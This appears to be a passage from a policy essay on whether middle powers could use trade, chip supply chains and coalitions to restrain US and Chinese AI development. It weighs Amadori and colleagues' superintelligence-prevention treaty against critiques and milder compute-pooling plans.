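Amadori and colleagues propose the most ambitious plan for using this leverage. They want middle powers to form a coalition that prevents anyone, including the United States and China, from developing artificial superintelligence. They present this as an alternative to the Vassal's Wager, in which a weaker state bets its future on one superpower. Coalition members would accept inspections under a system such as the one in Articles IV to IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Scher and colleagues expect the United States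 and China to lead, but the middle-power coalition would start without them and press them to join.

Members would first apply pressure through trade, by stopping exports of AI-related hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restricting imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since it bars its members from selling certain chemicals to non-members.

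Penalties would then increase as a country outside the system pursued more dangerous research, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would set the red lines and the penalty for each in advance, so a superpower would know what to expect. Because all members would act together, the superpower could not retaliate against one member as if that member had acted alone.

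In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence by treating the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This could justify using force before anyone had attacked them. Many non-aligned states would struggle to accept this. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Non-Aligned Movement has long opposed looser readings that would let strong countries attack weak ones first. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Training an AI model is further from an armed attack than building a reactor that might one day make material for a bomb.

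Amadori and colleagues hope that members would never need to go so far. The first superpower to join the coalition could badly weaken the other, which would then face the rest of the world alone. They argue that joining would at some point become more attractive than racing. This would have to happen early, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was close and would bring total victory might accept even complete isolation for a few years.

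#### Who could reach the thresholds?

The agreement would take effect only when its signatories together had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Governments could therefore sign without facing a confrontation while the coalition was still too small to win one.

The IMF forecasts a world economy of $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, so the coalition would need a combined GDP of $24.7 trillion. The UN projects a world population of about 8.3 billion, so the coalition would also need about 1.66 billion people. The calculation below takes the largest economies from *Largest economies in the world* (2026), a list of 20 with the same IMF forecasts. The allied group is the twelve NATO and Pacific allies on that list: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland,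 South Korea, Spain and Turkey.

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Reaches both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NAM members | About 15.5% | About 59% | No |
| All NAM members, Brazil and Mexico | About 19% | About 64% | No |
| Twelve allied middle powers | 26.5% | 8.6% | No |
| Twelve allies and India | 30% | 26% | Yes |
| Twelve allies, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 30% | 20.7% | Yes |

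NAM has more than enough people but too little output, and the allied middle powers have the opposite problem. Adding every other NATO member except the United States would raise the allies' share of population only to about 10 percent. Adding India alone would bring in enough people. Without India, the allies would need several of the largest developing countries, and losing any one of the four in the table would put the coalition below the threshold. Newer IMF figures lower India's GDP from $4.51 trillion to $4.15 trillion, but these results stay the same.

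Economists often adjust GDP for price differences between countries, because a dollar buys more in India than in Japan. With that adjustment, NAM's members have more than a quarter of world output and would reach both thresholds alone, so the treaty would have to specify which measure it used. Market exchange rates are the better guide to economic pressure, because countries pay for imports at those rates.

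A state's size is also an imperfect guide to its leverage over AI. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have about 7 percent of world GDP and less than 3 percent of the population, but they control the hardest steps in making chips. MIRI argues that a partial coalition could work if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition of NAM members, Brazil, Mexico and Canada would pass both tests in the treaty but control almost none of these.

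### Would Washington give in?

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), he argued that no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, because the subject is too polarised, control over AI is too strategically important, and defying foreigners is an easy way to win votes.

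Leicht praises Amadori and colleagues for being honest about what it would take to force a superpower to stop, but calls their plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps". Any member of the coalition could gain a lot by defecting, and the members would have very different politics. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

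More broadly, Leicht objects that campaigners ask middle powers to use their scarce influence on a global cause. Leicht would prefer that campaigners help these governments with problems they can address themselves, such as defending against criminals who use AI and preparing to lose jobs and tax revenue to foreign companies. A government that became stronger in this way might later be able to influence AI development too.

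Amadori and colleagues reply, in effect, that governments should compare joining a coalition with what would happen without one. If they are right about the race, a government that keeps its trade with Washington may still lose its independence, or its whole population, within a few years. One of the treaty's drafters conceded in an online discussion that the first version had not dealt with American pressure on individual members, and suggested heavy penalties for leaving. The drafter thought the coalition would hold only if leaders were deeply convinced of the danger, including the risk that a superpower with superintelligence would dismantle their state. Economic measures might at least slow the superpowers' programmes while members organised a military deterrent.

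Leicht has the stronger argument about the present. No government has endorsed the treaty, and the 20 countries that signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models in September did not promise to sanction anyone. But the argument that leaders will never take such risks depends on their beliefs, which could change quickly after a serious accident. If the accident happened late in the race, the coalition might already have lost its leverage.

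### Milder plans

#### Pooling computers and models

Some writers want middle powers to jointly build AI systems that none could afford alone. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written after the June export order, makes the boldest such proposal, a shared frontier model. The likeliest members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but Leicht doubts they would reliably join because they depend on American security guarantees. Members would commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, so that leaving later would gain them little.

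The United States might respond with tariffs, less intelligence sharing and a block on Nvidia chips, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of an interview from that month. Members could threaten in return to withhold their own supplies for chip-making. Leicht let readers take the essay as either a plan or proof that the idea was unrealistic, and told the interviewer, Reed (2026), that the project probably would not happen.

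ECFR's *Capability club* proposes a smaller arrangement, in which the European Union would let other middle powers use its planned "gigafactories" in return for money and access to their computers. Each gigafactory is to hold up to 100,000 advanced chips. But the EU opened its tender only in July 2026, with up to €10 billion in public money for as many as seven sites. By comparison, five American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion that year, according to Brookings.

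Brookings proposes that allied countries concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where it thinks they have better data and customers care who controls the system. Governments would promise to buy from one another's companies, giving those companies reliable income. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. It would also leave some American control in place. For example, Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 chips from Nvidia, an American company.

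Most of these plans are for allies, but Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* includes India, a non-aligned country. It proposes that India contribute engineers and start-ups, France low-carbon electricity and computing power, and Japan precision hardware. It compares the idea to Airbus, which European countries created because none could compete with American aircraft makers alone. Together, the three could threaten to switch to open models or to chips based on RISC-V, an open design standard that no company owns. The threat is more credible for models than for chips, because no RISC-V chip yet matches Nvidia's best chips for training models.

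ECFR also suggests that the club offer its AI to countries in the Global South as an alternative to American and Chinese systems. That would give these countries a better fallback if a negotiation failed. But they would still be customers, with no automatic say in how the club ran its models.

#### Access in return for data centres

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes making the United States depend on its partners. Liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would host secure data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access to the best models. Developers might welcome this, because having computers abroad would strengthen their position in disputes with the US government.

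But a developer's guarantee would not bind the US government. The June 2026 order also cut off customers who used Anthropic's models through data centres in their own countries. An effective guarantee would have to come from the US government, and the host would need some way to respond if that government broke it.

Forethought also suggests buying shares in AI companies. So far, owning shares has not protected countries from losing access. The state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar bought into Anthropic in 2025, but both countries lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. A larger stake would be expensive, since Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, Associated Press, November 2026) and one percent would have cost about $17.5 billion.

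Forethought thinks American promises will be credible only if middle powers are willing to turn to China and sell it chips and chip-making equipment instead. Later, they could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. Forethought admits that its chip suggestion is far outside what governments would now consider. Non-aligned states could turn to China more easily, since their policy is already to hedge between it and the United States, but few have chips to redirect.

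#### Carney's coalitions

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for cooperation in a speech at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*). He argued that a country negotiating alone with a much stronger one "accept[s] what's offered", and that such countries compete to be the most accommodating. He also argued that building resilience together would cost less than each country building its own fortress.

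Carney proposed that Canada join different coalitions for different issues, a method called "variable geometry", rather than a single bloc. On AI, Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. On minerals, it was forming buyers' clubs based in the G7, a group of rich democracies, to reduce dependence on concentrated supplies.

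A buyers' club shows how allied and non-aligned interests can differ. Canada and Japan want secure and affordable minerals, while Congo and Indonesia want higher prices and more refining at home. A club of rich buyers could use its size against the producers, but it could also offer them long contracts and pay for refineries, which would give them an alternative to Chinese companies.

GPPi's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism and Honesty* (2026) welcomes the ambition of Carney's speech but finds the speech too optimistic. CEPS's *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (2026) sees India and Brazil as the countries to win over. Carney, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and the European Union have already taken their ideas to New Delhi. India's membership would matter at least as much to Amadori and colleagues' treaty as to a middle-power coalition,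 but Carney asks for much less than they do.

### Why coalitions break

A coalition can fail even if all its members want it to succeed. Suppose ten countries can each contribute 4 to a common effort, and each contribution brings every one of them a benefit of 1. If all ten contribute, each has a net gain of 6. A country that contributes nothing while the other nine contribute gains 9. If all ten reason this way, none of them contributes and the effort produces no benefit.

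Free-riding is easier to prevent in a club that shares computers than in a coalition to prevent superintelligence, because the club can refuse access to a country that has not contributed. Nobody could exclude a country from the safety of a world without superintelligence, so a country could benefit without joining the coalition. Amadori and colleagues' trade restrictions are meant to solve this problem by making it expensive to stay out, but each member would also lose some of its own trade by enforcing them.

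Unequal costs make the problem worse. The cost of an embargo on chip-making machines would fall mainly on the Netherlands and Japan, while more than a hundred other countries would share the benefit. Those countries could compensate the two, but the richest potential contributors are mostly allies with costs of their own.

A great power can also break a coalition by making a good offer to one member. Leicht asks whether Britain would refuse if Washington offered it large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. Satisfying one member takes much less than satisfying the whole group, and each member knows that another may accept first. The European Union has a law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, that lets it retaliate jointly when another country puts economic pressure on a member. No comparable arrangement covers India, Brazil or Indonesia.

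Outsiders also have reasons to doubt Europe as a partner. In January 2026 the European Parliament asked the EU's highest court to review the EU's trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc that includes Brazil. DGAP, a German policy institute, warned that the resulting delay would damage Europe's credibility with the countries it hoped to attract.

The 1973 oil embargo is a rare example of developing countries using leverage together. That October, Arab producers, all members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), cut production and stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands because both countries supported Israel. Prices roughly quadrupled within months, and the Arab producers gained money and diplomatic attention. But importing countries saved energy and bought from new fields in Alaska and the North Sea, and the share of world production held by OPEC, the wider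 exporters' group, fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third by 1985. Poor importers such as India and Kenya, also NAM members, had to pay the higher prices too.

Dependence on American protection affects allies most. South Korea and Japan have two of the strongest positions in chip-making, but American troops help defend both against nuclear-armed neighbours. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, and insisted in the same speech that this should not weaken its relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). India could defy Washington over AI without losing an alliance, but it would risk tariffs and losing its supply of chips, and it makes no machine that American chipmakers depend on.
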